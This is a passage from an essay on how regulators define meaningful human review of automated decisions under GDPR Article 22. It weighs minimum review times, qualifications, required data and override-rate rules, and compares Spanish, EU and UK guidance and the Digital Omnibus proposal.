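A data protection authority could penalise token review more easily if the law set numerical minimums. If it required five minutes of human attention per file, the delivery company's log would prove that an employee who approved each deactivation within seconds had broken the rule. The Guidelines contain no such rules. Their three criteria form what lawyers call a standard, which is like a duty to drive carefully rather than a 50 km/h speed limit, so someone has to judge afterwards whether the review was good enough.

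### Time, qualifications and data

A minimum time per case would expose the worst workloads. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which means reading about 21 pages a minute.

No single minimum review time suits every process. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts checking that a photo shows a person driving with judging whether the driver is committing an offence, which may take longer. Files also differ within one process. If the bank's clerk had to spend five minutes on each of 200 rejected applications, the work would take 1,000 minutes, or more than two working days. If 180 of those files needed only one minute each, the minimum would add 12 unnecessary hours, which the clerk could spend doing something else with the files open.

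A cap on the number of files per shift is better than a fixed time per file, because a reviewer can still spend one minute on an easy file and twenty on a hard one. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes such a cap but leaves the number to each EU institution.

A required qualification would be easy to check, and it would have given Uber something definite to show the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. However, a diploma in lending doesn't show that a clerk knows where a particular score goes wrong, and requiring one would exclude a clerk with fifteen years' experience and no diploma. Training can also become obsolete when a system's logic changes, so the EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system.

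The most promising of these rules is probably one that lists the data every reviewer must see. The list could cover the system's inputs, its result, the main reasons for the result and anything the data subject has submitted. An inspector could compare the list with the clerk's screen in a few minutes, and a bank could not comply by making its decisions worse. But nobody can predict every fact that might be relevant, such as the bankruptcy of an applicant's employer. The list would therefore have to be a minimum, with reviewers free to look further, and the law would still need a standard for when they should.

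### A minimum override rate

A minimum override rate would do the most harm. Suppose the law required reviewers to change at least 5% of the decisions they review. A bank's system rejects 1,000 applicants, 10 of them wrongly, and the clerk who reviews the rejections overturns only those 10. The clerk's override rate is 1%, so the bank has broken the law. To comply, the clerk must also overturn 40 correct rejections.

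| | Results changed | Wrong results afterwards | Meets the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | No |
| Excellent clerk, changing only errors | 10 | 0 | No |
| Excellent clerk, meeting the minimum | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Clerk who picks 50 files at random (average) | 50 | 59 | Yes |

In general, if a share *e* of *N* results is wrong and the rule requires reviewers to change a larger share *m*, even a reviewer who catches every error must wrongly change (*m* − *e*) × *N* correct results. For the bank, this is (0.05 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 40. If the bank improved its system so that only two rejections were wrong, the number would rise to 48.

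The bank could avoid those mistakes by setting the cut-off so high that the system rejected many applicants whom any clerk would approve. The clerks would then meet the minimum override rate without effort, so the minimum would reward the bank for making its system worse. The EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as evidence of a badly designed system, which an institution should not put into use until it has dealt with the risks.

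The rule would also miss some reviews that deserve a closer look. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Those officers would only just meet a 5% minimum for departing from recommendations, yet the EDPS thinks the figure raises questions about whether they were exercising their own judgement.

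Respondents to the Dutch consultation described another problem, "selective automation bias", in which an assessor follows the algorithm for one group of people and relies on human insight for another. A clerk who changes 10% of the results for one neighbourhood and none for an equally large one changes 5% overall.

The override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate. The UK regulator took this approach in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It said decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition protects an excellent clerk who left 990 rejections unchanged and can use their notes to explain why.

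### What the Dutch consultation asked for

Companies, government bodies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to a consultation on human intervention by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. They wanted more legal explanation, practical examples and clear definitions, but the authority's May 2025 summary records no request for a minimum review time or override rate. Many of the questions concerned other parts of Article 22, such as what a "decision" is and when one "significantly affects" someone. Some respondents also asked about human intervention after a solely automated decision.

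The final guide did not address the terms "decision" and "significantly affects", so an organisation can follow all of the guide's advice on reviewers and still not know whether it needed a reviewer.

Respondents also wanted to know which types of data are better suited to human assessment than to an algorithm, and how to deal with bias in both assessors and algorithms. They noted that public and private organisations may be subject to different legal frameworks, so one set of numbers may not work for both a tax office and a delivery company. Some thought that people should be involved earlier and that an algorithm should not give the assessor a finished decision. An override rate would be meaningless in such a process because there would be no result to override.

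Several respondents asked about the legal status of the guide, which is not binding. An organisation that departs from it should still have a good explanation ready, because the authority that wrote it also investigates breaches. A court could accept that explanation even if the authority did not.

Another respondent, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), proposed that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". This is sensible, but these four adjectives need defining too, like the one they replace. CAIDP also proposed a duty to terminate a system when human control is no longer possible, which is more exact.

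### Spanish, EU and UK guidance compared

The AEPD, the EDPS and the ICO have all described in more detail what a reviewer needs, though for different purposes. The AEPD explains how to assess human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPS states that its 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation. The ICO applies UK law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not fix what "meaningful" requires, but it lets ministers make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

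| | Spain (AEPD) | EU institutions (EDPS) | United Kingdom (ICO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An assigned power to alter the result, without pressure, and a procedure that allows it in time | Working means to override the system, and no fear of the consequences | "Authority, discretion and competence" to alter the decision before it takes effect |
| Competence | Ability to evaluate the decision, and knowledge of the system's capabilities and limits | Expertise in the field, and training that includes examples of the system's failures | Required, with attention to whether managers rely too much on scores |
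| Data | The person's data, how the controller collected them, and context the system ignored | Enough to understand and evaluate the result, without overloading the reviewer | In its hiring example, scores, profiles and answers, plus other factors such as CVs |

All three regulators expect the reviewer to be able to act before the result affects anyone, and none considers formal permission enough. They differ more on data. The AEPD wants reviewers to be able to know everything that shaped the automated result, including the assumptions built into the model. The EDPS is more concerned with how information affects people. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when given incorrect recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. The two positions are compatible if the bank makes all the information available to the clerk but puts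 only the most useful part on the first screen.

Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS adds a condition to those in the Guidelines. It expects reviewers to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they actually try to prevent unfair or harmful results. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices. Employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. Inspectors can examine such targets, although they can't measure intentions directly.

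The EDPS also defines "meaningful" demandingly, as covering only involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This excludes a clerk who changes files at random, even though that clerk influences many results. Taken literally, the definition could also exclude a careful clerk who checks a system that happens to make no mistakes.

The ICO has gone furthest in applying the standard to token reviews. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, covers employers who mostly believed that their software only supported decisions. The ICO saw evidence that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Hiring managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

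In the ICO's case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated. The manager's involvement is therefore meaningful for some candidates but not others, as with the bank clerk who could overrule only approvals.

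The ICO also does not count the specialists who help design a scoring model as human reviewers, because they finish their work long before anyone applies. But it does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a decision for it to count as a review. The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

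### The case for an open standard

The legal scholars Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert concluded in 2023 that case law had accepted the Working Party's standard of meaningful intervention, but that the standard was still hard to define. They argued that human intervention would not work without proper governance, which data protection impact assessments could help set up. These assessments are a reasonable alternative to numbers, because the bank would have to describe its reviewers' role in advance and could then be held to that description. But this depends on organisations doing the assessments, and the Dutch tax administration had none for most of its selection tools.

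In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) finds that both laws fall short on the qualitative aspects of human oversight.

The best argument for leaving the standard open is that a review can fail in more ways than a list of rules could cover. For example, a bank could meet a time limit but hide the applicant's letter from its clerk, or show the clerk the letter but punish them for acting on it. The EDPS likewise sees "no one-size-fits-all model" and wants oversight adapted to the task and its risks.

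Under an open standard, however, a small company without a legal department can't easily tell whether its review is good enough, and a data protection authority may hesitate to defend its own view of "meaningful" in court.

A legal presumption could reduce both problems. If a reviewer approved 500 files at an average of ten seconds each, the law could presume that the decisions were solely automated unless the controller proved otherwise. An office that only compares number plates with photographs might be able to rebut the presumption, but a bank that reviews mortgages would not. Spending eleven seconds per file would avoid the presumption but would not prove that the review was meaningful, so controllers would have less reason to aim for that number. The EDPS has suggested a related "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, but it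 meant this as advice on how to treat such systems, not as a rule of evidence.

### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission has tried to clarify the exceptions in Article 22, but its proposal does not address the human reviewer. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the Commission put forward on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

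The Commission would replace the right in Article 22(1) with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed only in the three excepted cases. It would also specify that the contract exception can apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

The second change matters more in practice. At present, an applicant can argue that her bank did not need to automate its refusal because a clerk could have read her file. Under the proposal, the decision would still have to be necessary for the contract, but the fact that a clerk could have made it would no longer count against the bank.

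In *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, the law firm Steptoe expected the package to "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 64* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new structure in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, urging legislators to keep the prohibition in principle. A list of permitted cases may be logically equivalent to a ban with exceptions, but courts usually read exceptions narrowly and might read permissions more broadly.

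The member states seem to have listened. Ten days later, the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed the deletion. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes how that position would affect personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with the February deletion but does not confirm it.

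Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which it still lacked in late October. Disagreements inside the EPP, its largest group, had led Parliament to pause its talks at one stage, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Members had also tabled many amendments. *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules alone. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in early December 2026.

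If the Commission's wording returned, the three criteria would still matter, because the article would still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But fewer companies would need a reviewer before each decision. A bank could refuse 1,000 applicants automatically under the contract exception and have a clerk review only the 40 who object. The clerk would need authority, capability and the relevant data for that review under Article 22(3).

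Little would change for public bodies. A tax administration has no contract with a taxpayer, so without specific legislation or consent it would still need meaningful human involvement before any significant decision based on profiling. A credit bureau usually has no contract with the loan applicant either.

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the 2025 Act as replacing a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards" for most decisions. Yet the ICO still has to define meaningful human involvement, because an employer owes those safeguards only to candidates whose decisions lacked it. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

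### A revision of the Guidelines

It is unclear whether the EDPB plans to revise the Guidelines. It has some reason to, since they predate the SCHUFA judgment and so do not explain how a bank's careful review affects a score that nearly always decides the outcome. It also has a reason to wait, because if the Commission's version of the contract exception became law, the passage on when automation is "necessary" would be out of date and the EDPB would have to revise the Guidelines again.
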